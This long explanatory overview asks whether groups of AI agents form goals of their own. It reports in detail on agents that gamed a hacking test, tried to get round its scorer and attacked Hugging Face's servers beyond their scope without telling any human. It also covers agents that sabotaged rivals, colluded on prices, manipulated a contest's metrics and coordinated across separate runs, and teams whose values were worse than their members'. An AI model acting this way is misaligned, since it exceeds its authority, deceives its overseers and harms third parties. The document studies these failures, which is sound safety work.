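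Under the last rule, a randomly chosen citizen decides for everyone. Each decision comes from one perfectly rational person, but the country doesn't behave like an agent because the next decision comes from someone with different preferences. Part of the failure is just that a lottery is hard to predict, which also explains the baseline's large error. A model given the chosen citizen's identity could represent the country as an agent for as long as that citizen ruled.

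Jørgensen and colleagues present this as a proof of concept, with very simple citizens and no AI agents. But it shows that a group can be more or less of a collective agent, and that the rule for combining the members' choices can matter as much as the members.

Even when the simple model fits, it doesn't uniquely determine the country's goal. Doubling a country's whole utility function would leave its pollution unchanged, but this ambiguity is harmless because both versions always predict the same behaviour. The ambiguity matters when goals predict the same behaviour in every situation tested but different behaviour elsewhere. For example, "get reward" and "reach the good state" predict the same behaviour from the actor-critic pair as long as the good state is the rewarded one. Swapping the rewards distinguishes these two goals, but after any finite number of such experiments, other goals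 still fit the results. Research on inferring one agent's rewards from its behaviour faces the same problem, which is no easier for a group. An inferred goal is safest to use for predicting behaviour in circumstances like those tested.

### Stricter conditions

The causal test doesn't examine how the group works internally. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit ask for more in *Group Agency* (2011). According to Jørgensen and colleagues, List and Pettit require a group to have states that represent the world, states that motivate it, and a capacity to process both, though its members needn't share those beliefs or desires. A company might meet these conditions through its accounts, its strategy, and a board that revises the strategy when the accounts look bad, even if every director privately thought the strategy was a mistake.

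A group that meets these conditions is easier to deal with because you can reason with it. For example, you can show a board its own accounts and ask it to change its plans. But the conditions are harder to check from outside than behaviour is, and a group can do damage without meeting them. Termites eating a house probably have no colony-level beliefs about it, so the behavioural description is the one you need in that case.

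The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit, in *Hierarchical Agency*, thinks that the mathematics for such cases is mostly missing. Corporations consist of departments, which consist of people, and it is often useful to treat several of these layers as agents at once. He wants a theory that does for these layers what game theory did for conflict and cooperation, and he sets three requirements:

- Groups and members should be the same type of mathematical object. A theory in which agents vote and the result is a "contract" fails, because a contract isn't an agent.
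- The theory should be able to describe real situations, such as a whole that gains agency at the expense of its parts.
- Its objects should represent something like beliefs and goals.

The causal test meets the first requirement well, since it gives both a citizen and a country a policy and a utility function. It meets the others less well. It includes little about agents' beliefs, and once a country replaces its citizens in the simple model, the model no longer contains the citizens who might be in conflict with the country.

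One reader asked whether it would be enough to align whichever agent is at the top. Kulveit answered that what he meant by the top layer needn't be the most powerful one. He gave the example of a university's Tea Appreciation Society, which has some agency but much less than its members. His "superagent" is the whole group, whereas an orchestrator is only one member, so aligning the orchestrator would not determine what the group does.

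Another comment on Kulveit's post describes two agents who each have a goal but have no goal as a pair. In matching pennies, two players each show a coin, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Each player has a good reason to flip her coin so that her choice is unpredictable. But no goal makes flipping both coins the pair's single best choice, so the pair isn't jointly trying to achieve anything.

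### Measuring coordination in language-model groups

Jørgensen and colleagues only discuss how someone might apply their test to language models. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) ran a different test on actual models. It looks for synergy, which is information that the parts provide only when you take them together. For example, if a staircase light has a switch on each floor, you can't tell whether the light is on from the position of one switch, but you can from the positions of both. The opposite is redundancy, where the parts provide the same information, as two thermometers in the same room do.

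Riedl's agents played a guessing game from research on human groups. Each of ten agents proposes a whole number, and the total has to match a hidden target. The agents can't communicate, don't know the size of the group, and learn after each round only whether the total was too high or too low. If everyone reacts the same way, the group keeps overshooting. For example, if the target is 500 and all ten guess 60, the total of 600 is too high, so all ten drop to 40, and the new total of 400 is too low. Some agents need to keep their guesses while others change theirs, but they have no way to discuss who should do which.

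There were 200 groups of agents for each of three sets of instructions, and all the agents used OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The first set contained only the rules. The second also gave each agent a persona with a name, an occupation and a personality. The third included the personas and told agents to think about what the other agents might do.

One of the measures compares how well the group's current error predicts its next error with how well the members' separate guesses do:

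*S* = I(*V*ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(*X*ₖ,ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁)

*V* is the group's error, *X*ₖ is agent *k*'s guess relative to its fair share of the target, and I(·;·) is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A positive *S* means that the group's current error gives more information about its future error than the agents' guesses do when their individual contributions are added together. The measure can miss synergy because information that several agents' guesses share is subtracted once for each of those agents.

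All three kinds of group scored positive on average, and a second measure, based on pairs of agents, gave the same result. However, only about 3.5% of the individual runs were significant at the 5% level, which is no more than chance would produce. The finding depends on pooling the runs, which gives a combined *p*-value below 10⁻¹⁶. So Riedl has good evidence about groups of this kind in general but little about any particular group, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to monitor one.

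The kinds of group differed more in whether their members worked toward the same result. Riedl measured how well the guesses of three agents jointly predict the group's next error. This measure was close to zero with plain instructions and with personas, and clearly positive only when the agents were also told to think about one another. Even then, the guesses of three agents predicted the error no better than those of the best pair among them. Riedl concludes that the agents had mostly aligned with the same feedback signal.

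Even so, the success rate did not differ significantly between the three sets of instructions. Across groups, neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with both did better. This makes sense because a team needs a common direction and members who do different things. Three other large models gave broadly similar results, while agents built on a small Llama model mostly kept overshooting. Agents built on Qwen3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, could get stuck repeating the same reasoning.

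*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) builds on this experiment. It points out that when a team of agents beats a single agent, researchers often credit the team with being more than the sum of its parts, and it argues that they should measure this before claiming it. That would be an improvement, but a group can have synergy without having a goal. The staircase switches have as much synergy as two parts can have, and they aren't trying to do anything. The groups with plain instructions also had synergy, with little sign that it helped them hit the target. Hitting the target was also a goal set by Riedl's instructions, so the game can't show whether a group would come up with a goal itself.

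### A market, a band and a firm

A market can pass the causal test even though buyers and sellers want opposite things from a price. Say three people would sell a bicycle for at least £20, £40 and £60, and three others would pay up to £70, £50 and £30. In a textbook competitive market, two bicycles change hands. A single agent that wanted to maximise the total gains from trade would choose the same two buyers and two sellers. If the second seller now wants £55, there would be one sale in either case. "Maximise the gains from trade" is therefore a collective goal that no trader has. It takes no account of anyone outside the market. Real markets fit less well, for instance when one seller is big enough to hold back stock and push up the price. List and Pettit's conditions are a bigger obstacle, because although prices carry information, nothing in the market represents the goal or could revise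 it.

Jørgensen and colleagues mention an improvising jazz ensemble as a group that seems like one agent even without a leader, though they don't test it. Suppose the pianist changes key and the others follow. Both "stay together" and "follow the pianist" predict this. If the bassist then changes key and the pianist goes along with it, that rules out "follow the pianist". Riedl's measures would suit a band, since a recording captures what every player does at every moment, but two bands could get the same score even if one was trying to please the audience and the other to unsettle it. List and Pettit's conditions are harder to meet during a solo, when all the beliefs and intentions are in the musicians' heads. The band becomes more like a small firm, and comes closer to meeting the conditions, if the same four people keep accounts, plan a tour and stick to the plan.

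A firm comes closest to passing every test. When the price of steel rises, a car maker looks for ways to use less of it, and you can predict this without knowing any of its managers. The exception is a firm whose policy depends on which manager won the last argument. Such a firm is in the same position as a country with a random dictator.

A firm that passes may still fit several descriptions. *A Phylogeny of Agents* describes a hypothetical firm made up entirely of AI agents. An observer could see it as a market of ideas and goods, as a system that predicts its surroundings, or as a black box that maximises a utility function. The same firm could count as aligned under one description and misaligned under another. An auditor who saw the firm as a market might check that the agents dealt honestly with each other but never check what the firm as a whole was maximising.

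### The message board

In the Hugging Face incident, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to work alone exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Grinbaum (2026), in *The Hermon Moment*, argues that something formed there that had authority over its members but was not an agent in the way a corporation is. He calls it the Board, capitalized to distinguish it from the software that stored the messages.

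Grinbaum bases his argument on what he calls self-transcendence, in which an order that the members of a group produce themselves comes to constrain them as if from outside. The agents developed conventions as they went along, such as ways of claiming a shared resource or telling others to stop. Agents that read the board later treated these conventions as reasons to act. One wrote in its reasoning, "We should obey collective." The order also outlasted individual agents, whose projects passed to successors, and no single leader created it.

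Grinbaum uses "authority" to mean only that agents took the Board's prescriptions as reasons, which doesn't make those prescriptions legitimate. Some agents disobeyed them. Unlike a corporation, the Board had no stable membership, no single procedure for reaching decisions, and no way to be held responsible as a body. It would therefore be hard to say whose beliefs and motives List and Pettit's conditions should apply to.

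Grinbaum acknowledges weaknesses in the evidence. An agent's written reasoning may not reveal what caused its behaviour. The logs were also too long for anyone to read in full, so investigators relied partly on AI systems to pick out revealing exchanges, and nobody knows how typical those are.

Having authority over members is also different from having a goal. Grinbaum compares the Board to a queue. A queue constrains everyone in it, since people go to the back because of what the others are doing, but it has no goal. The actor-critic pair has a goal but nothing resembling a rule that its parts obey. So even if Grinbaum is right about the Board, the agents might have had a collective goal or only shared habits.

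Grinbaum also gives a reason to distrust the impression that the group had a goal of its own. Within days of the investigators' report, journalists were writing about a swarm and a hive mind, as though the group had been a single character from the start. Grinbaum compares this to the ancient Jewish story in which two hundred angels swear an oath on Mount Hermon and become a single band of rebels. The logs contain no such oath, only many small exchanges. Casting the collective as the villain makes the story easier to follow, but it can also draw attention away from the people who designed and supervised the agents.

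A causal test would be a better guide to whether a group has its own goal than a story about its behavior. Someone would have to run the agents again with something changed, because a log records only one run. They could remove a coordinator and see whether other agents took over its work, or move the group's apparent target and see whether the group still pursued it.

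## Goals that groups of AI agents have formed unprompted

Nobody can currently rerun the Hugging Face agents under different conditions, because OpenAI has deactivated the model behind most of them and doesn't let even its own researchers use it. Researchers therefore have to rely on the record of what the agents did. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) traces much of that record message by message. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI let the three work on its premises for six days in July and August 2026.

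### How the aim changed

Starting July 7, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems used as a test. Each agent had to break into one program through one specified flaw and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in. Under the instructions, using any other route counted as a failure. OpenAI assigned no other goal and intended each agent to work alone.

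The task was unintentionally impossible for an estimated 30 to 40% of the programs in ExploitGym, because the specified flaw didn't lead to the flag. One agent with an impossible task named itself PHASEONE10841 after the task. Late on July 8, it noticed that other agents were using the same internal server and left a message there asking for ideas. Within hours, more than 50 agents were posting on what became the message board.

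Asking for ideas still served the assigned goal, but agents with impossible tasks soon began seeking a passing score without a solution. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any problem in the set. But the published ExploitGym paper, which they had read, led them to expect that an automatic scorer would check their transcripts (the logs of what each agent did and wrote) and fail any agent that had got the flag illegitimately. Their main shared aim became to learn how the scorer worked and get a cheat past it.

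As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI wasn't using such a scorer, and an agent could have got full marks by submitting the flag. The mistake was hard to correct because an agent stopped running once it had submitted, so it couldn't tell the others that it had passed. Hundreds of agents therefore spent days trying to get round a check that apparently didn't exist.

Agents saw Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, as a place to find clues, and some hoped it held records of other ExploitGym runs. On July 10, an agent called 38148c found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, and early the next morning it found a way to read files from the company's servers. Hundreds of agents then stopped what they were doing. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board in that period joined the attack. By July 13, about 700 of the board's roughly 1,200 agents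 had taken part.

Early accounts gave a simpler motive. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* described the goal as stealing test solutions. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and list every motive it found:

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
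| Finding a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping peers | 21 |

When the system had to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. So the early accounts were right that agents wanted test material, but most agents probably wanted it to learn about the scorer. The investigators had no time to check the classifications in detail, and they say these two motives were often hard to tell apart.

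### Whether the aim belonged to the group

Nearly every agent aimed to learn about the scorer, so this was a generated goal that many agents shared rather than an emergent one in the strict sense. Better evidence that the group had a goal of its own comes from agents that put their own tasks at risk for it. Agents ran experiments whose results would arrive only after they had stopped, which makes sense if the goal is as many passes as possible for the group, but not if each agent cares only about its own score.

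Many of these volunteers had little to lose, though, because they had already seen a flag they shouldn't have seen and believed that this disqualified them. "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational," one wrote. The agent that had thought up one kind of experiment dropped out of it minutes before submitting, because it judged the risk to its own result too high. Someone who treated the whole board as a single decision-maker would have predicted most of the volunteering but not that withdrawal.

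At least part of the project continued after the agents leading it stopped. Around 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at once, for reasons the investigators don't know, including all eleven that the analysis had identified as the main coordinators of the attack. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply, perhaps because the aim had depended on the coordinators, but perhaps because many ordinary agents had stopped too, or because the attack had turned up little about the scorer. The next day, some of the remaining agents went back to breaking into OpenAI's own software server, with a different agent coordinating them.

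### Roles and promises

About ten hours after the board began, an agent arrived that had the same task as the founder but could use much more computing before it had to stop. The founder sent it a file of notes, and the newcomer began handing out work. "We should build [a way to delegate], not own everything," it reasoned. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. Investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that originated with the newcomer, in some cases through other agents.

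Nobody had appointed this agent. It had the notes, a large budget and a habit of giving orders, which other agents followed. It wasn't in charge of everything, though. The attack on Hugging Face had other coordinators, including an agent called JAN183411, which took on the role after being the first to run its own code on the company's servers.

Agents also developed rules for shared work. They used HOLD to tell others to wait and VETO to forbid an action, and only a file's "owner" was allowed to change it. In one case, a file owned by agent B disappeared while B wasn't answering. Agent D had a copy but hesitated to restore it because only B was supposed to write there. D looked up how the team had handled an earlier absence, announced a countdown, gave others time to veto, and then restored the file. When B returned, it thanked D. Other agents followed the same rules only in form. One announced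 a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none came.

After cases of mistaken identity, some agents began to sign messages cryptographically so others could check who wrote them. Nineteen agents had sent 429 signed messages by the end of July 13. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signature without checking it.

The rules had some force even when they went against an agent's own interests. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and talked them into experiments that would probably ruin their tasks. One of these agents, KAM1196A, agreed, saying "We should obey collective", the line that Grinbaum takes as a sign of the board's authority. But it later tried to delay the experiment by two hours. Another agent replied that KAM1196A's task was already worthless, that the result would save hundreds of others, and that it should honour its commitment.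 KAM1196A wrote that its gut told it not to throw away its remaining budget, but added, "Yet continuity and fairness says go". The investigators think it went ahead but aren't certain.

### Agents that refused

Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their scope. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Saying so very rarely stopped them. The investigators describe only one agent that stayed out of the attack altogether, because it had concluded that the activity was malicious. Another carried on but decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines.

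A veto worked in one case. An agent that had found a way to send email considered emailing a Hugging Face user to ask for access to the user's private dataset. It asked the board for consent or a veto, and dropped the idea when another agent vetoed it as social engineering, which means tricking a person into giving access. The vetoing agent went by 38148C, so it was apparently the same one that had found the credentials and the way into Hugging Face's servers.

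No agent told a human. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered doing so. They decided that reporting wasn't their job, or saw no obvious way to do it and didn't look for one. Some took their concerns to the board instead, much as an employee might raise a concern with her team, but here the team was running the attack.

### How far to trust the findings

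Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at July 7 to 13. OpenAI says its agents had been using unapproved message boards in training since May and kept breaking into its systems after July 13. An account of how these goals formed that is based on this review therefore starts about two months late. The agreement also excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a pattern, and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

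OpenAI could strike out any non-public information, and it allowed only thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from redactions they point out. They also admit that the need to keep AI companies willing to invite outsiders in affected some of their judgement calls.

Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis of the roughly 1,300 transcripts. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The investigators warn that its summaries may exaggerate how well the agents coordinated, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked some entries, though every case the investigators found was an obvious small test.

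The basic sequence of events is better established than the agents' motives. The investigators could trace messages to the agents that wrote them, and they estimate that their transcripts cover just over 90% of the activity on the board. The claim that 97% of the agents wanted to know about the scorer is based on one AI system's reading of what other AI systems wrote about themselves.

### Three agents with incompatible instructions

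Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which one agent could succeed only if the others failed. In each trial, three copies of one Claude model worked on the same piece of server software, written in Python. Anthropic told each copy to move the software to a different programming language, and at first none knew that the others existed. They had four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 trials for each model.

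Agents running on every model that Anthropic tested quickly took the other agents' changes for deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage each other. They disabled each other's accounts, ran programs that kept killing their rivals' processes, and disguised their own code as another agent's. Nobody had asked them to do this. Each agent set itself the subgoal of stopping the others because it had mistaken two colleagues with different orders for enemies.

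Anthropic recorded whether one agent won by force, all but one gave up, all three agreed to a truce, or the conflict never ended. Its Mythos 5 model reached a truce in 98% of trials, while most trials with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or not at all. In many of the truces, agents removed their malicious code, left apology notes and asked for a human to step in. However, the more capable Mythos models often locked the other agents out before making peace.

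In several trials, the Mythos 5 agents made a truce by agreeing to hold a contest, which the best-performing version would win. The agent writing its version in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and wrote in its notes that it should not be caught "metric shopping". The losers conceded gracefully. The agents had replaced their three assigned goals with a shared goal, keeping the fastest version, that none of their instructions included. If you had asked for the software in Go, your agent would have negotiated away your request without your knowledge.

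Anthropic built this situation to produce conflict, and it was testing its own models, so the percentages don't show how often such conflicts occur in ordinary use. But it says the idea came from behaviour it had seen in real deployments.

### Copies that make the same choice

Agents can also end up with the same goal without agreeing on it. Anthropic asked a group of agents to work together and each create something impressive. Over half of them chose either a program that renders images by tracing rays of light or a compiler that can compile itself. In another experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time gave their branch of the code the same name. These agents had the same model, similar instructions and nothing else to tell them apart, so many of them gave nearly the same answer to an open question.

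This is harmless when the answer is a name, but it did more damage when agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity. Each agent tried to get in first by sending repeated requests, up to 30 a second. In one run, the agents made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

Identical reasoning can also produce cooperation that nobody wants. In a pricing game, three to eight agents sold the same product, each instructed to maximise its own profit. If the wholesale price is 10 and one seller charges 15, a rival can take its customers by charging 14.99, and in theory the undercutting continues until the price is barely above 10. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed the channel, they matched each other's prices to the penny by watching the public listings. Keeping prices up was a shared goal that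 served each agent's assigned goal, and the agents still pursued it when they couldn't message each other.

A group can also be slow to give up a mistaken view when one member knows better. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts known to all four agents pointed to the wrong option, while the facts pointing to the right one were each known to only one agent. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17 to 36% for groups of the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. The mistake about the ExploitGym scorer was harder to correct, since perhaps no agent on the board knew the truth.

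Copies don't always act alike, however. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same instruction to look for security flaws in 15 software projects, along with a forum for discussion. The agents built tools and came to specialise in different kinds of flaw. What they had read on the forum by then may have been enough to make them differ. The group found 266 flaws. When Anthropic counted only flaws in the parts of the code that independent agents had also searched, the group had found about as many per unit of computing as the independent agents.

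### Proposed causes

Impossible tasks are the best supported explanation for how the Hugging Face incident began. An agent that can't succeed honestly has a reason to look for another way, and this search led agents to the server where the board was. The agents on the board therefore weren't typical. Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, points out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already exploring how to cheat. The most scrupulous agents may never have arrived, which helps to explain why so few objected. Anderson published on the day the METR and Redwood report came out and didn't have its findings.

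But impossible tasks explain only why the agents cheated, not why they contributed to the board. An agent could have read the board for hints without contributing anything, and the investigators noticed almost no agents doing this.

According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents as subagents was an important cause. A subagent learns that a message from another agent may be an order, and it may keep treating messages that way when the sender has no authority over it. OpenAI says it keeps agents isolated in most of its training but lets them delegate to one another in some. One of its researchers suggested the same explanation to Wijk and colleagues, who weren't allowed to pursue it. The table of motives offers only modest support, because an assignment from another agent appears among the reasons of just 25 of the 100 agents. Most of them seem to have joined without an order.

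Anthropic's models may show something similar. Anderson reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found copies of Mythos 5 using public code repositories to coordinate across test runs that should have been separate. He thinks Anthropic probably trains subagents too, but this is unconfirmed. He would be less worried if such training explained most of the behaviour than if agents had learned on their own that recruiting others is useful. A company can change how it trains subagents, but agents could learn the value of help from almost any difficult task.

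One agent also treated its peers' conduct as a reason to continue. It recognised that the attack was out of scope and then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Anderson takes this as a sign that bad behaviour spread through the group, though he acknowledges that it may have been partly an excuse, since these agents were already inclined to cheat. About 20% of the agents were taking part until one of them confirmed that the way into Hugging Face's files worked, and then the share rose rapidly to over 90%. This timing suggests that learning the attack would succeed was also a factor, along with seeing peers join in.

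Persistence probably made all of this worse. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists as a lesson that persistence is valuable but can amplify misalignment, and OpenAI called the main model in the attack a "highly-persistent internal model". An agent that gave up easily would have reported that an impossible task was impossible. The easiest way to start separating these causes would be to remove the impossible tasks from ExploitGym and see whether similar agents still form a board.

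### Whether rogue groups become more ambitious

Anderson argues that groups of agents acting against their instructions will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents they form from. He gives three mechanisms, which he calls formation, drift and selection, and expects all three to grow stronger as agents become more capable.

An ambitious goal takes more computing, skill and access than a modest one, so an agent that pursues it alone is more likely to get stuck and recruit others. Groups should therefore form disproportionately around ambitious goals. The founder of the board did ask for help after getting stuck, as this argument predicts, but its goal was modest. It was looking for a single flag and got stuck because someone had set an impossible problem. Anderson expects that, as agents improve, mainly those with ambitious goals will still get stuck. But even very capable agents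 will get stuck on modest tasks if people keep setting impossible ones.

Goals drift inside a group because agents occasionally acquire new ones. An agent with an ambitious goal wants more influence, so it tries harder to win others over. Suppose two goals start with ten supporters each. Every hour, each supporter of the ambitious goal approaches two agents, each supporter of the modest goal approaches one, and one approach in twenty succeeds. The two camps then grow by 10% and 5% an hour. After two days, the ambitious goal has about 970 supporters and the modest one about 104, provided there are enough agents left to convert. But if agents are only half as willing to adopt the ambitious goal, both camps grow at the same rate. Anderson concedes that nobody knows how willing they are.

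He also concedes that the aim of the Hugging Face group stayed modest. He says the agents wanted the answers to the test, but the investigators found that most seem to have cared more about the scorer. Either way, they wanted to pass a test. Their methods escalated much more than their aim did, from asking for a hint to attacking a company. In the table of motives, 66 of the 100 agents wanted generally useful infrastructure or credentials, and by July 13 some had administrator access to OpenAI's software server. So the records, which cover less than a week, show some drift towards gaining power as a subgoal.

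When people shut down some groups of agents, any that survive will tend to be the persistent and secretive ones. Anderson infers that these will also be the more ambitious, but this is doubtful, because a goal can be both persistent and trivial, like that of a subagent that keeps checking train prices for weeks. His example of this selection is that OpenAI wiped a message board without noticing it, and agents later set up another. But the wipe on July 6 erased the old messages, and the agent that founded the main board on July 8 didn't know about another board that had started five hours earlier, so it seems to have come up with the idea independently. A disposition in the model to create such boards probably survived the wipe. OpenAI's researchers told the investigators that the models involved had been improvising them since at least May.

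Anderson also wrote that there was no evidence of any agent trying to report or stop the group. The investigators confirmed that there was no evidence of reporting, but they did find the refusal and the vetoes, which stopped particular actions but did not stop the attack.

There is some evidence that bad ideas don't spread easily. According to Anderson, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) studied how misaligned ideas pass from agent to agent and found the risk easy to reduce at present. He suggests that this may only show how hard it is to simulate ideas that would catch on. The rapid growth of the attack is a reason to take that caveat seriously, although the agents involved had a motive to listen that agents in a simulation may lack.

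Anderson says his argument loosely follows a post by Hu and Mallen on the indirect risk that groups of agents could help AI systems take over. A post on Redwood Research's blog makes a case of this kind that doesn't require the agents to have ambitious goals. Agents that care only about their current task could still leave behind badly weakened security systems, a lasting foothold inside an AI company, or ideas that spread into future models. A later system with larger aims could then use these. The Hugging Face records contain a small example of such a legacy. After July 13, a new set of agents found the old board and adopted their predecessors' practice of signing messages.

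## Whether safe members make a safe group

Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were probably looking for a way to cheat before they met, so the incident can't show what happens when well-behaved agents work together. Researchers mostly test the safety of one model at a time. Anyone who relies on those tests for a group is assuming something like this argument:

1. Each member has acceptable goals and accepts correction.
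2. These properties are compositional, meaning that a group has them whenever all its members do.
3. So the group has acceptable goals and accepts correction.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. The first is hard to establish, and even if it is true, the second could still be false, because only some properties of the parts carry over to the whole. A wall of red bricks is red, but a wall of lightweight bricks can be heavy. Safety involves good judgement, good values and willingness to accept correction, and each of these may or may not carry over from the members to the group.

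### Majorities that contradict themselves

Suppose three agents vote on whether to delete a company's old customer records. They all accept that the company should delete the records if doing so is both legal and useful, and otherwise keep them.

| | Legal? | Useful? | Delete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | yes | yes | yes |
| Agent B | yes | no | no |
| Agent C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

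Each agent is consistent, but most think deletion is legal, most think it is useful, and most think the company shouldn't do it. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) describes a court in which most judges find that there was a valid contract, most find that the defendant broke it, and most find the defendant not liable. In an engineering example from *Approximate Judgement Aggregation* (2010), two thirds of a committee think a protocol is secure and two thirds think it is scalable, but only a third would deploy it.

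The group has to decide which votes count. *Logics for modelling collective attitudes* (2017) distinguishes two procedures. In a conclusion-based procedure, the agents vote only on whether to delete the records. In a premise-based one, they vote on legality and usefulness, and the answer follows from those votes. The records are kept under the first procedure and deleted under the second. An orchestrator that puts each condition to a panel of subagents and combines the answers is using the premise-based procedure, perhaps without anyone having chosen it.

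With a third condition, the group can even do something that every member opposes. Suppose the deletion must also be reversible, and A objects only on legality, B only on usefulness and C only on reversibility. Each condition passes two to one, so the group deletes the records, although all three agents would have kept them. Checking each agent's judgement separately would have revealed nothing wrong.

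Voting only on the conclusion prevents this, but it leaves the group without reasons for its decision. If you asked the group in the table why it kept the records, it couldn't name a condition that failed. Such a group is hard to correct by argument and would struggle to meet List and Pettit's conditions for group agency.

The premise-based procedure also gives agents a reason to lie. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) studies how hard it is for a member to get a result it prefers by misreporting its opinions. It's easy in the table's example, where Agent B thinks deletion is legal but pointless. If B votes "not legal", the majority on legality changes and the records are kept. An agent that cares about the right outcome may therefore mislead people about the law.

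A better voting rule won't remove the problem altogether. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no rule can meet a few natural requirements and always avoid contradictions. Roughly, the rule must handle any consistent set of opinions, treat all members alike, and settle every issue in the same way, using only the votes on that issue. The premise-based procedure gives up the last requirement, since it ignores the agents' opinions on deletion.

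According to *Judgment aggregation in non-classical logics* (2017), however, majority voting is sure to stay consistent if the issues have the "median property", which means that any inconsistent set of statements includes two that contradict each other. Any two majorities share at least one member, so if majorities accepted two contradictory statements, somebody would have to accept both. Three majorities needn't have a member in common, so three consistent agents can collectively accept a contradiction. Majority voting by consistent agents therefore stays consistent on a single yes-or-no question, but may not on a decision that depends on several conditions.

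### Teams with worse values than their members

Experiments can test whether good values carry over from individual agents to a team. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared single agents with teams built from the same model. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, and their main results are for the company's Claude Opus 4.1.

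A simulated consultancy handled ten of the twelve tasks. Its managers, specialists and interns email one another, and one agent writes a proposal for a client. Each of these tasks resembles a case in which a US federal agency acted against a company, for example over discriminatory lending. A software team handled the other two tasks, with a project manager splitting the work and coding agents approving each other's changes. In one task, the team had to recommend 50 news articles from a collection in which false stories tended to attract more views. In the other, it had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

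Every result got a business score and an ethics score. Seven language models from different providers marked the proposals from 1 to 7. Their ethics marks came from eight questions based on Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how its models should behave. For the software, the ethics score was the share of false articles or of missed sepsis cases. Shen and colleagues claim only to measure whether a model that follows its developer's published standard when working alone still follows it in a team, not ethics in general.

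With Opus 4.1, teams scored higher on business and lower on ethics than single agents. In one task, a bank wanted to earn more from lending, and its data showed that its most profitable customers included poor households that kept refinancing their loans. A single agent refused to target those households and proposed a programme to improve customers' finances. A team proposed finding customers in postcodes with household incomes below $45,000 and keeping them refinancing. It also planned documents to defend the policy to regulators. Shen and colleagues report on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog that, on a scale from 0 to 1, single agents averaged 0.1 on business and 1.0 on ethics for this task, while teams averaged 0.8 and 0.35.

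Refusals explain only about a fifth of the difference between single agents and teams, although single agents refused more often and a refusal automatically looks ethical. On the 1-to-7 scale, single agents led by 2.92 points overall and by 2.27 when Shen and colleagues left out all refusals. The researchers also had people rate 74 proposals without knowing which came from teams. People gave single agents 0.72 on average and teams 0.38, while the language models gave the same proposals 0.85 and 0.42. The difference was smaller for people than for the models, relative to the spread of their ratings. Only one person rated each proposal, and none of the raters was an expert in ethics.

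The transcripts suggest two causes. First, when a manager splits a task, it tends to leave out constraints that don't belong to any one piece. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but agents that only searched the web or projected revenue did their jobs without considering the whole proposal. Second, when some agents did object, others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. Reviewers didn't help much. They tended to run the existing tests and approve the work, and Shen and colleagues suggest that having a reviewer may even make the other agents less careful.

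In the news task, for example, one agent wrote documentation saying that the system would minimise misinformation, while another wrote code that ranked articles higher the more likely they were to be false. In that run, 88% of the articles the team recommended were false, compared with 20% in the matching run by a single agent. This looks more like a misunderstanding about what a score meant than a decision to spread lies. Shen and colleagues accept that poor coordination can cause ethical failures, and the false articles would be equally bad for readers in either case.

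They repeated the experiment with the newer Opus 4.5. The table shows how much higher or lower teams scored than single agents on the 0-to-1 scale.

| Setting | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.550 | +0.062 | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| News | +0.087 | +0.098 | −0.142 | −0.142 |
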